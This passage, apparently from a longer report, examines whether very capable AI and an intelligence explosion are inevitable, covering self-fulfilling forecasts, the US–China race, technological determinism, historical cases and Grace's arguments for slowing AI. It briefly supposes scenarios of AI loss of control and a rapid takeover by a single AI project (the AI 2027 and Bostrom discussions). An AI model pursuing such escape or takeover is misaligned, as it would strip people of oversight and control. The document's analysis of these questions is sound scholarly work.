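A bank run does not follow this arithmetic because it has a tipping point. The bank survives and the rumour fades unless enough depositors worry that it becomes sensible for everyone else to run too. Banks are also unusual because their survival depends directly on what depositors believe. Whether a machine can design a better machine does not depend on anyone's beliefs, although those beliefs can attract funding for the attempt.

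### Building to the curve

Technology is a closer comparison than banking. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that technical trends stay steady partly because engineers expect them to. Economists had called such trends "natural trajectories", and he objected that the phrase makes a trend sound as if it continues without further human help, like a stone once it has been thrown.

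MacKenzie's main evidence is the speed of supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, such as tenfold every five years. Designers used these estimates to work out how fast a new machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer, for example, told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he needed another factor of 2.5, which he got by making several processors work in parallel.

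The estimate also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have been more likely to fail. It would also have cost more, and few customers would pay over $20 million. Designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was realistic.

This is good evidence because it comes from someone who made the decision and could explain it, but it is limited. MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the Japanese designers, though he thought they had reasoned in a similar way. Also, most of the ETA10's planned gain came from faster chips, which someone else had to make. The expectation explains why the designer looked for the remaining factor of 2.5.

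Those chips followed a trend of their own, Moore's Law. MacKenzie complained that economists and sociologists studied the effects of Moore's Law while hardly anyone had published research on its causes. He suspected that it, too, was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Harro Van Lente (1993) described a general mechanism in *Promising technology*, in which promises turn into requirements. If chip makers promise a denser chip in two years, their equipment suppliers must have the next machines ready by then, and a chip maker that falls behind schedule loses customers to one that doesn't. From the 1990s, the industry wrote these expectations into shared roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when.

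MIT Technology Review's *great expectations* calls Moore's Law by far the most successful case of keeping technical progress in line with past promises. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* compares it to the laws of economics, which depend both on material scarcity and on what influential people announce. The rise in research effort that Thorstad cites fits this view, since firms were willing to pay for it partly because they expected their competitors to stay on the curve. But promises were not enough on their own, since the doublings slowed in the 2010s even though the industry had every reason to want them to continue.

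People can also help to fulfil a forecast they dislike. Some people opposed making nuclear missiles more accurate, because accurate missiles might make a first strike tempting. But many of them assumed that greater accuracy was inevitable and that no arms treaty could stop it, so they did not fight it. MacKenzie thinks their silence helped make greater accuracy possible. This is the most relevant of his examples to AI, because it suggests that a forecast can work by discouraging opponents as well as by encouraging builders.

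He did not claim that every prophecy fulfils itself. He wrote that many confident technical predictions fail and that the material world helps determine which trends can last.

### The race and the machine

Fisher and Severini apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors within the AI space have come to believe it is so". Anyone who believes AGI is coming, and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, has a strong reason to try to be first. Competition might also push AI forward without such beliefs. Fisher and Severini think that if people appreciated how hard it is to be confident about AGI, governments and others would have more room to influence its development.

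This claim reverses Vinge's argument that competitors would never hold back. If they race because they believe AGI is coming, a change in that belief could slow them down. But Fisher and Severini make the claim in their conclusion without testing it. They examined what forecasters wrote but not how investors or governments responded.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a fuller account of the mechanism in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, and calls it "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that companies describe each improvement in their models as a step towards AGI, and journalists repeat the claim. Investors then fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to lie there, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other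 kinds of AI research lose money and people. He concludes that the range of possible futures narrows to fit the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources", whether or not it was accurate.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, made a similar case in 2025 about what it calls the mythology of AGI. It argues that talk of AGI lends the subject "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company does not build it, another supposedly will. It also argues that the companies need investors to believe a great breakthrough is close, because their technical strategy requires ever more computing power.

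These accounts tend to conflate the race to build AGI, in which companies spend enormous sums, with AGI itself. Belief in a forecast can be enough to produce the race, much as belief in the rumour produced the queue at the bank, but it can produce AGI only if AGI is feasible. The AI Now Institute argues both that AGI is largely a myth and that the myth is driving development. Despite the apparent contradiction, both claims could be true if the forecast brings about the spending but not the technology.

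The critics' own history includes many forecasts of human-level AI that failed to bring it about. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have promised it in "a couple of decades" since at least the middle of the twentieth century, and have kept pushing the date back. He thinks this is useful to companies, because the date is always near enough to justify investment now but far enough away to postpone accountability. But if such predictions fulfilled themselves easily, one of the earlier ones should have come true.

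In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to advance AI in general and drew support from fears that Japan would dominate the field. The initiative failed to meet its own goals, despite this support and a confident forecast. The AI Now Institute recounts this history as a warning against repeating the mistake. It is also evidence that belief and money are not enough to make a forecast come true, though much larger sums might achieve what a billion dollars could not.

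### Who gains from inevitability?

According to the critics, AI companies benefit most from these forecasts. O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence help to justify huge valuations for firms that have yet to show a reliable profit. He thinks warnings help too, because executives who say that AI could destroy humanity can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. The AI Now Institute adds that the forecasts give governments an excuse for inaction, and that firms which already control data and computing power would become even more powerful if anyone did build AGI. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Dejan Grba (2025) says that institutes with corporate leanings help the industry to spread such speculation by studying the dangers of AI, but this is more an accusation than a finding.

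It is easy to believe that companies benefit from the forecasts, but harder to show that they make them for that reason. O'Sullivan writes that the shift of attention from present harms to distant catastrophe is "neither accidental nor benign". His best evidence is from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was profit and never saving humanity.

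The episode shows that an investor and the staff had more power than the board, but not whether Altman or his employees believed what they said about AGI. People who sincerely expected AGI might also have wanted to keep the chief executive they trusted to build it. O'Sullivan himself says that believers in existential risk often staff the companies' safety teams.

On O'Sullivan's account, warnings about AI help companies to avoid regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects the opposite motive. He has accused some of those who give such warnings of being "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who want regulation that would shut out new competitors. Both could be right about different companies, but we learn little from explaining a chief executive's statement by self-interest if we could explain any statement that way.

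A forecaster's motive hardly affects whether a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. A rumour started by an honest depositor can empty a bank as fast as one spread by a rival banker. Motive does affect how far an outsider should trust a forecast, but a claim that is useful to a company can also be true. Arms manufacturers profit when people expect a war, and that expectation is sometimes correct. The sensible response is to look for evidence from people with less to gain. The AI Now Institute does this when it cites a survey from early 2025 of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This question covered only one route to AGI, so the answers are weak evidence about whether another route would work.

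### Three manifestos and their policies

Forecasts may also change which policies government officials consider. The STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls the visions that guide such choices "sociotechnical imaginaries". She defines them as visions of desirable futures that people hold collectively, perform in public, build into institutions and expect advances in science and technology to make possible. A government that sets up an agency or a funding programme around a vision gives many people a stake in it.

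In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Papyshev used this idea to study how stories about the risks of AI limit what governments do. They chose one manifesto from each of three camps. A text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented those who fear human extinction, and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented those who want to speed AI up. The third text came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms to marginalised communities. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much it leaves to human choice.

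They concluded that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all take deterministic positions. MIRI expects disaster unless governments act together to halt or restrict AI development. Andreessen explicitly rejects determinism but treats free markets and technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR says that people can reshape or refuse AI, but expects it to deepen existing inequality unless communities resist.

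Oldenburg and Papyshev use the word "deterministic" very loosely here. As they describe the texts, each is a conditional forecast, which says what will happen unless people take some action and then urges them to take it. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development, a proposal that assumes development can be stopped. Each text does narrow the choices by offering one remedy and treating the others as useless or harmful, but a dogmatic argument need not be determinist. MIRI's text is also an awkward example of an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense, because an imaginary is a vision of a desirable future and MIRI's text warns of human extinction.

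Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same assumptions in government policy. A 2023 US executive order set extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They think this assumes that more computing always means more capability and more danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into levels of risk, which they think assumes that officials can identify the risks in advance. These are fair criticisms of the rules, but a government can overrate its foresight without believing that technology follows its own course.

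The larger gap is between the manifestos and the policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and that someone would have to interview the people involved to find out. If a law resembles a manifesto, officials may have taken ideas from it, or they and its writers may have noticed the same facts.

Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, though each country imagines a different future with it. They argue that this creates a "lock-in", because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. This is close to Van Lente's mechanism, and it is a reason to expect governments to find it hard to change course once they have spent the money.

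### Do warnings feed the race?

People who warn about AI can reply that they are trying to make their forecasts false. Fisher and Severini describe a warning that got a quick response. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said that the world must take the warnings seriously. These proposals fall far short of preventing a catastrophe, but a self-defeating prophecy would begin with this kind of response.

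The AI Now Institute thinks that such warnings mostly backfire. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, they attract customers and investors and encourage the United States to keep the technology from China, for instance through export controls. It even says that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. Its source for that claim is an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, explained why the technology now frightened him. The interview cannot show how his warning affected investment. Export controls are ambiguous evidence too, because they may sharpen the rivalry but also make it harder for China to get chips.

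A race between the United States and China drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and this shaped the argument over whether the scenario could help to bring about what it predicts. Soon after Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it, the researcher Saffron Huang objected that they were making the future they feared more likely. She thought they made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and obscured the points at which people could act. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had said that they aimed to predict events accurately, not to recommend what the scenario's characters do. They hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future, and they invited readers to write alternatives, with prizes for the best.

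That answers the charge that they wanted a race or thought it could not be avoided, but it does not settle how readers would react. In the scenario, racing leads to a loss of control, which gives readers a reason to slow down, but the rival is only months behind, which gives them a reason to speed up. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. He took the danger seriously but still reasoned like a competitor, though he may well have thought about China this way before he read the scenario.

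Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. If forecasters who expect a dangerous race say nothing, the companies will still make their own forecasts to investors, and the public will hear less about the danger. A forecaster who worries about performativity can instead state the forecast's conditions prominently and describe in equal detail what would happen if people acted differently. In the invented example of AGI, *k* was positive when the forecast attracted investment and negative when it led to precautions. The way a forecaster presents the forecast could affect which of these effects is stronger.

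### How to detect the effect

A forecast can come true without having caused anything. On his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly discusses a curve of rising vehicle speeds that pointed to spaceflight in the late 1950s and a Moon landing soon after, when even enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke didn't expect a landing until about 2000. Sputnik was launched in 1957, as the curve had indicated, and astronauts reached the Moon twelve years later. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deeper trend. It could have helped to bring about these events only by influencing people who knew about it, or others who responded to them, so a historian would have to find out whether the Soviet and American engineers, or those who paid them, had seen it.

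Merton used another kind of test. White trade unionists in the United States had excluded black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking by leaving many black workers with few other jobs. His evidence was that strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had begun to admit them. The equivalent test for AI would be to find companies or countries whose expectations of AGI changed while their other circumstances stayed much the same, and see whether their spending changed.

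It is difficult to tell whether forecasts increase investment, because both respond to progress in AI. When AI improves quickly, forecasters bring their dates forward and investors spend more, and this would happen even if no investor read a forecast. Comparing spending before and after a famous forecast would therefore exaggerate its effect. Private documents and interviews would help more. MacKenzie got his best evidence by asking a designer how he had chosen a target, and researchers could ask the people who approve AI companies' budgets how they make their decisions.

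An experiment could control for the common cause. Researchers could randomly assign officials or investors to read a forecast that AGI is near or one that it is distant, then ask what they would fund or regulate. They could also test whether a warning that stresses the rival produces different answers from one that stresses the loss of control. This would measure what people say they would do after reading one document, which differs from what they do after years of hearing the same prediction from colleagues and competitors. To learn whether the forecast had made AGI more likely, researchers would also need to know how much progress the extra money buys.

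## Does competition push AI development along one path?

Competition makes it likely that somebody will build very capable AI, but it is much weaker evidence about when that will happen, what form the AI will take, or whether an intelligence explosion would follow. The best defence of technological determinism rests on competition rather than on any inner force in technology. If societies that decline a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, then after enough time nearly every surviving society will have it, whatever people wanted. Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on this idea without developing it.

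### Dafoe's defence

In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) first looked at how scholars use the term. He searched for it on Google Scholar and took the 20 highest-ranked references from each of three leading journals in science and technology studies. He concluded that "technological determinism" is mostly a term critics use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. His sample comes from the field that turned the term into a criticism, so it is a poor guide to how economists or engineers use it.

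To make the term more useful, Dafoe applied it to a family of claims that place more emphasis than usual on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society. This makes determinism a matter of degree, and someone can think one tendency is strong and the other weak. For example, one historian might think the stirrup appeared by chance and then transformed medieval warfare, while another might think inventions come in a fixed order but each society uses them in its own way.

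Bostrom (2009) also thought that part of the quarrel comes from the word "technology". *The Future of Humanity* uses it so broadly that it covers language, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings. On that definition, much of what a sociologist calls society counts as technology, so it is not surprising that technology shapes society. The claim is bolder, and harder to defend, if "technology" means only devices.

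Dafoe argues that constructivists and determinists may both be right, mainly because they work at different scales. Someone who studies a few English bicycle makers over twenty years will find quarrels between groups of riders, while someone who compares whole continents over two centuries will find that industrial countries all ended up with similar railways, electricity and bicycles.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion fit awkwardly into this scheme. They describe an enormous change, but many of them place it within a few years and at a handful of companies, which is close to the scale at which Dafoe expects constructivist explanations to work well.

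### How selection works

Dafoe called his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It works roughly like this:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies with more power conquer, outsell or outgrow their rivals, and the rivals copy them to avoid that fate.
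4. Over time, the combinations that succeed in competition spread, even if many people dislike them.

People still make the choices, but a society that chooses badly may not last, so fewer choices can be sustained. Dafoe treats this as one case of a more general theory of selection, which can also include constructivism. Riders did the selecting in the history of the bicycle, whereas armies and markets do it in his own theory.

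Japan is a clear historical case. In the 1630s its military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, confined foreign trade to a few channels and banned the building of ocean-going ships. No strong enemy was near, and for two centuries the policy did Japan little harm. Meanwhile Western navies acquired steam engines and guns that fired explosive shells. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had no ships that could stop him. It lifted the ban on large ships that year and signed a treaty in 1854. After a change of regime in 1868, Japan's new leaders built railways, arsenals and a conscript army, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

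Competition made it very hard for Japan to go on without modern warships, but the timing depended partly on when the United States wanted ports in Asia, because Japan had refused such ships for as long as its rivals stayed away. Japan's leaders also chose among foreign models, following Britain's for the navy and first France's, then Prussia's, for the army. China had faced similar pressure since the 1840s and responded quite differently. Selection can explain why few countries still rely on wooden sailing warships, but not when each country gave them up or what it built instead.

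The pressure also depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start equally rich and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1% to 2% a year. It needs about 70 years to become twice as rich as the other, which is long enough for a government to ignore the difference. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 10%, the same gap opens in about nine years. Anyone who expects AI to have the larger effect should expect few countries to hold out for long, but this argument uses a forecast of what AI will do to support a forecast that people will build it.

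### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom argued for a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In his technological completion conjecture, he proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, whichever machines they use to do it.

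His main reason is that neglected technologies get easier to develop as other fields produce better instruments and general knowledge, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. If a project costs a billion dollars today and its cost halves every two years, it will cost about a million dollars after twenty years and about a thousand after forty. Only some governments and large companies need to refrain to keep a billion-dollar project from being built, but almost everybody must refrain once it costs a thousand. Rivalry would speed this up, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

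The condition in Bostrom's conjecture concerns research as a whole, so a ban on AI research would still satisfy it as long as other science continued. Chalmers would count such a ban as a defeater, so it would not refute his conclusion. Bostrom's conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail or that people would reach the same capability another way. If neither happened while other science continued, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom allows for this when he mentions technologies that people could develop but never will. He also allows that some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort.

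He did not endorse strong determinism. He thought that if history were rerun, inventions might accumulate slowly, without an Industrial Revolution. He also pointed out that people who obtain a capability may never use it. The conjecture sets no deadline, so superhuman AI that took three hundred years of patient work would satisfy it as well as AI that arrived in an intelligence explosion.

### "Already written"

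Few people have defended determinism as openly as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain, and argue that barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. They expect nearly the same inventions to arrive in nearly the same order, and "in roughly the same way", whatever people choose now.

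Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that societies with no contact have developed similar technologies. They also cite failed attempts at control, such as American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, to argue that people cannot forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them.

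Barnett and colleagues then apply this to AI. They conclude that AI able to replace workers completely will be more competitive in nearly every job than AI that only assists them. Somebody will therefore build it, they argue, even though some people hope that companies will stop at AI that assists workers. For example, a worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

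The cleaning example leaves out prices. A person with a good vacuum cleaner may be cheaper than a thousand robots for many years. The example also doesn't show that machines will take over jobs in "roughly the same way" everywhere. Most households that stopped washing dishes by hand bought a dishwasher, which looks nothing like a robot standing at a sink.

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, points out that Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and later say only that people cannot refuse technologies with a decisive advantage. The later claim is much easier to defend, and it is close to Dafoe's. Drago thinks it is also unfalsifiable, because whenever people decline a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. Barnett and colleagues,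 for instance, call human cloning an apparent counterexample but answer that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. That may be true, but their claim would be easier to test if they had said in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive.

Drago also objects that Mechanize ends the essay by recruiting engineers, which people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to do. This objection is weaker, because someone who thinks an event is certain may still want it sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten automation. But if some people can hasten it, others can delay it, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible.

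A self-described technodeterminist, replying in *Water Above the Ocean*, distinguished the claim that technology determines what society becomes from the claim that a highly automated world will be good by default. The writer found no real argument for the second claim. Barnett and colleagues do list possible benefits, including medical cures and material abundance, but competition doesn't guarantee any of them, since it favours whatever helps a competitor win.

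### What simultaneous invention can show

Heilbroner had already used simultaneous invention as evidence of a fixed order, and Barnett and colleagues add more cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of extracting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office. Kelly (2010) compared technological development with biological evolution, suggesting that if history were replayed, much the same inventions should appear in much the same order.

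Gray's work shows that the telephone could have been invented without Bell, but not that it would have appeared under different laws or in a society with no use for it. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, and hoped to profit from the same patent system. Historians can check what would have happened without Bell by looking at Gray, but they have no similar comparison for a United States with different laws or needs.

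AI companies have even more in common. They read the same research, hire one another's staff, buy similar chips and seek money from many of the same investors. When several of them release similar models within a few months, that is good evidence that no single company could prevent such models by dropping out, but little evidence about what would happen if they all faced the same restriction.

Barnett and colleagues also use the chip maker Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so they infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. But the prerequisites included decisions by companies and donors. Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, though Drago thinks it could have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI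 began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago says such choices brought advanced AI decades closer. He doesn't establish a figure that large, but even a five-year difference would matter a great deal to a forecast that gives a date.

Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out the things that people could have invented but didn't, and nobody can compile a list of those. To find out whether inventions come soon after they become possible, a historian would have to work out when each one first became possible and measure the wait.

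People have sometimes gone a very long time without using or matching an earlier invention. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations each developed. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use carts, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. The ancient Greeks built a geared calculator for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

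The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish has the same weakness. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, both societies had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although their ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years. This suggests that large farming societies face similar problems. But the Spanish also had iron, ocean-going ships and horses. People in Europe and Asia had been smelting iron for well over two thousand years, while people in Mexico had not started. If isolated societies can be that far apart on iron, their similarities are no basis for predicting whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2030 or 2130.

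### Societies that took another path

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which societies took unusual technical paths. Maas's examples in *No True Scotland* include the Khitan, who ruled part of northern China with a dual system of government, Pacific islanders who navigated with charts made of sticks, and Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing.

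A determinist may answer that such societies were too remote from modern industry to matter. Maas replies that this answer needs a rule for deciding which societies count, and he argues that the usual rules are flawed. If a civilisation must have stone monuments and a standing army to count, for example, it is circular to argue that all civilisations converge on them. Such a rule would also leave out relevant cases. Neolithic Britons who lived close to subsistence raised Silbury Hill, an earthwork comparable in volume to the Egyptian pyramids. The Indus civilisation had cities, trade and a script but was apparently much more egalitarian than other early states. These cases count against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that certain social structures "must emerge" at particular stages of development.

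Maas takes more seriously the view that only the path to the Industrial Revolution matters. He replies that historians still disagree about what caused it. If cheap coal was decisive, choices about mining matter most, but other choices do if the cause was the printing press or a culture that prized improvement. Without an agreed cause, nobody can say which earlier technologies were dead ends. He adds that the effects of one technology can be easier to isolate in premodern societies, because the next one took longer to arrive.

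Maas accepts that recent history is usually the better guide, and asks only that people not dismiss older evidence in advance. That is reasonable, but it weakens Barnett and colleagues' argument more than Dafoe's. Dafoe's mechanism implies variety where competition is weak, and navigators in the Marshall Islands had no European rivals for most of the history of stick charts. AI companies in California and China, by contrast, compete for customers now and follow each other's results closely. To challenge Dafoe, Maas would need examples of societies that faced strong rivals, refused a technology that seemed useful, and did well anyway.

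Maas raises one difficulty that directly affects Dafoe's argument. Historians know most about the winners, so they tend to conclude that whatever the winners had must have helped them win. A fair test would include societies that had the useful technology and still lost. Maas mentions the end of the Bronze Age, when established states fell to the Sea Peoples, who had a narrower range of technology.

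### Mistaken rivals and changed rules

Rivals may also be wrong about what gives an advantage. Walton (2019) observes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into the same assumption. The Dupuy Institute, applying the ideas of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, expects armies to keep offsetting deadlier weapons by changing how they fight, so that battles remain indecisive. It thinks this is also the likelier result for robotics and AI, though it leaves open that they might prove more decisive.

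Competition is slow to correct wasteful spending when rival governments waste money in the same way, because neither falls behind the other. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany spent heavily on battleships, and the German fleet then stayed in port for most of the war. Competition can therefore push everyone along the same path even if it leads nowhere useful. This is a reason to expect a race for AI, but not to expect the winner to gain what it hoped for.

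States can also change what competition rewards. Because the law bans the sale of untested medicines, a drug company loses nothing to domestic rivals by refusing to sell them. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised when wind and solar power could not compete with coal. He says they now cost about the same as fossil fuels or less. Barnett and colleagues could answer that electricity is an easy case, since a buyer gets the same current from a wind farm as from a coal plant. Drago hopes that AI designed to help workers could likewise become a competitive alternative to automation, but he concedes that steering technology this way is hard, and nobody yet knows whether such AI could keep up with automation.

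Governments can regulate competition more easily at home than abroad. No authority can impose rules on the United States and China the way a regulator can on two drug companies, so the military competition in Dafoe's mechanism is harder to change than the economic competition. The two countries can still make agreements, and countries have given up some technologies, but each has to trust the other or be able to verify that it is complying.

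Dafoe doesn't conclude that people should give up. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, he responded to the complaint that treating AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of agency. He said that groups trying to shape history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. By then he worked at Google DeepMind, which is competing to build AGI, but his advice follows from his theory. If selection is strong, persuading one company to stop will achieve little because its rivals will take its customers, but a rule that applies to all of them changes what competition selects for.

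### From capable AI to an intelligence explosion

Of the four claims that critics call determinism, competition best supports the claim that a given technology is bound to arrive. But it makes arrival only likely, and only while several rivals can build the technology, expect to gain from it and have no binding agreement to abstain. Competition also gives some support to the claim that technology determines social outcomes, since Japan had to reorganise its army and its state, but this support is limited because Japan and China reorganised differently.

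Competition gives much less support to the claim that technical change follows its own logic, because companies and governments create the competitive pressure and can alter it, though rarely alone. Barnett and colleagues give a reason why companies would want machines autonomous enough to need no supervision, but this doesn't show whether engineers can make them.

The arguments so far concern whether somebody will build very capable AI. An intelligence explosion requires more, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage recognised in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Brundage did not accuse Bostrom of determinism, although one might expect that charge from someone at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes, where he then worked. He called the book by far the best work on the subject and thought it had demolished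 the idea that people could ignore the risks. But he wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid explosion and takeover, which depends on complex questions about innovation and society. He also found it thin on governance. For example, Bostrom wanted rival AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how to bring that about in a competitive market.

Brundage reported several doubts about the intelligence explosion itself, two of which bear on competition. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many people and firms, and that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so one project is unlikely to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If he is right, competition makes a takeover by a single AI project less likely, although the whole industry could still accelerate together. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of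 a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it then improves. Since 2015, larger training runs have repeatedly produced better AI models, which weakens her doubt for AI but doesn't show that progress would keep speeding up once AI did the research.

Barnett and colleagues are the strongest determinists in this debate, but they argue for full automation and do not claim that AI will design ever better AI. They come closest when they predict that automating the industries behind innovation will bring an unprecedented age of invention. Chalmers argued for something like an intelligence explosion but did not claim that anyone was bound to start it.

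Some invented probabilities illustrate the gap. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that competition will produce AI able to do all AI research. Given such AI, the reader sees a 50% chance that *r* is above 1, meaning each improvement comes faster than the last, and, if so, a 70% chance that neither a chip shortage nor slow approval holds the process back. The chance of an explosion is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 33%. Fiercer competition would not change how common good algorithms are. It might raise the 70% by making companies less willing to wait for approval, or lower it by dividing the available chips among more rivals.

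## Can societies slow or redirect AI development?

Societies have often slowed or abandoned technologies that looked valuable, and AI companies halted some of their own work in 2026. It is much less clear that rival companies and governments could stop together, or that a halt would last.

Some of the people who most fear superhuman AI deny that its development is inevitable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it hopeless to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She thought they held the two projects to different standards of ambition. She also rejected the underlying assumption that the world must follow a fixed technological path.

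### Technologies that nobody hurries to build

Grace's main evidence is that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Nobody builds a machine for spreading caviar on roads, for example, because it would be useless. She argues that AI that would probably destroy its makers is similar, since they would have no reason to want it. The argument holds only if the makers agree about the danger, and she acknowledges that they may be committed to a mistake.

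She therefore turns to technologies that do have value. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. Other valuable technologies were slow to arrive even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but no one seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

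The history of penicillin is good evidence that a large potential benefit does not automatically attract effort. It offers less hope that societies can slow or redirect a technology once powerful people want it. Wartime governments had the drug in mass production within about five years of the start of serious work on it. AI already has the money and attention that penicillin lacked in the 1930s.

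Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country signs and is then tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, because there is little to gain from it, and few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful, because it would look odd. Similarly, if AI research became disreputable, many people might avoid it without any agreement. Her examples are deliberately ordinary, and neither involves a rival who could gain wealth or power by doing what others avoid.

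### When does it pay to race?

Rivalry makes AI development hard to slow, but Grace used simple games to argue that it need not produce a race. In one, two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there is also some chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. The table gives one player's average result.

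| Chance of disaster | Build, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back | Build, rival builds | Hold back, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

With these payoffs, each player's best choice depends on the chance of disaster. Below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold if each trusts the other to keep to it. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

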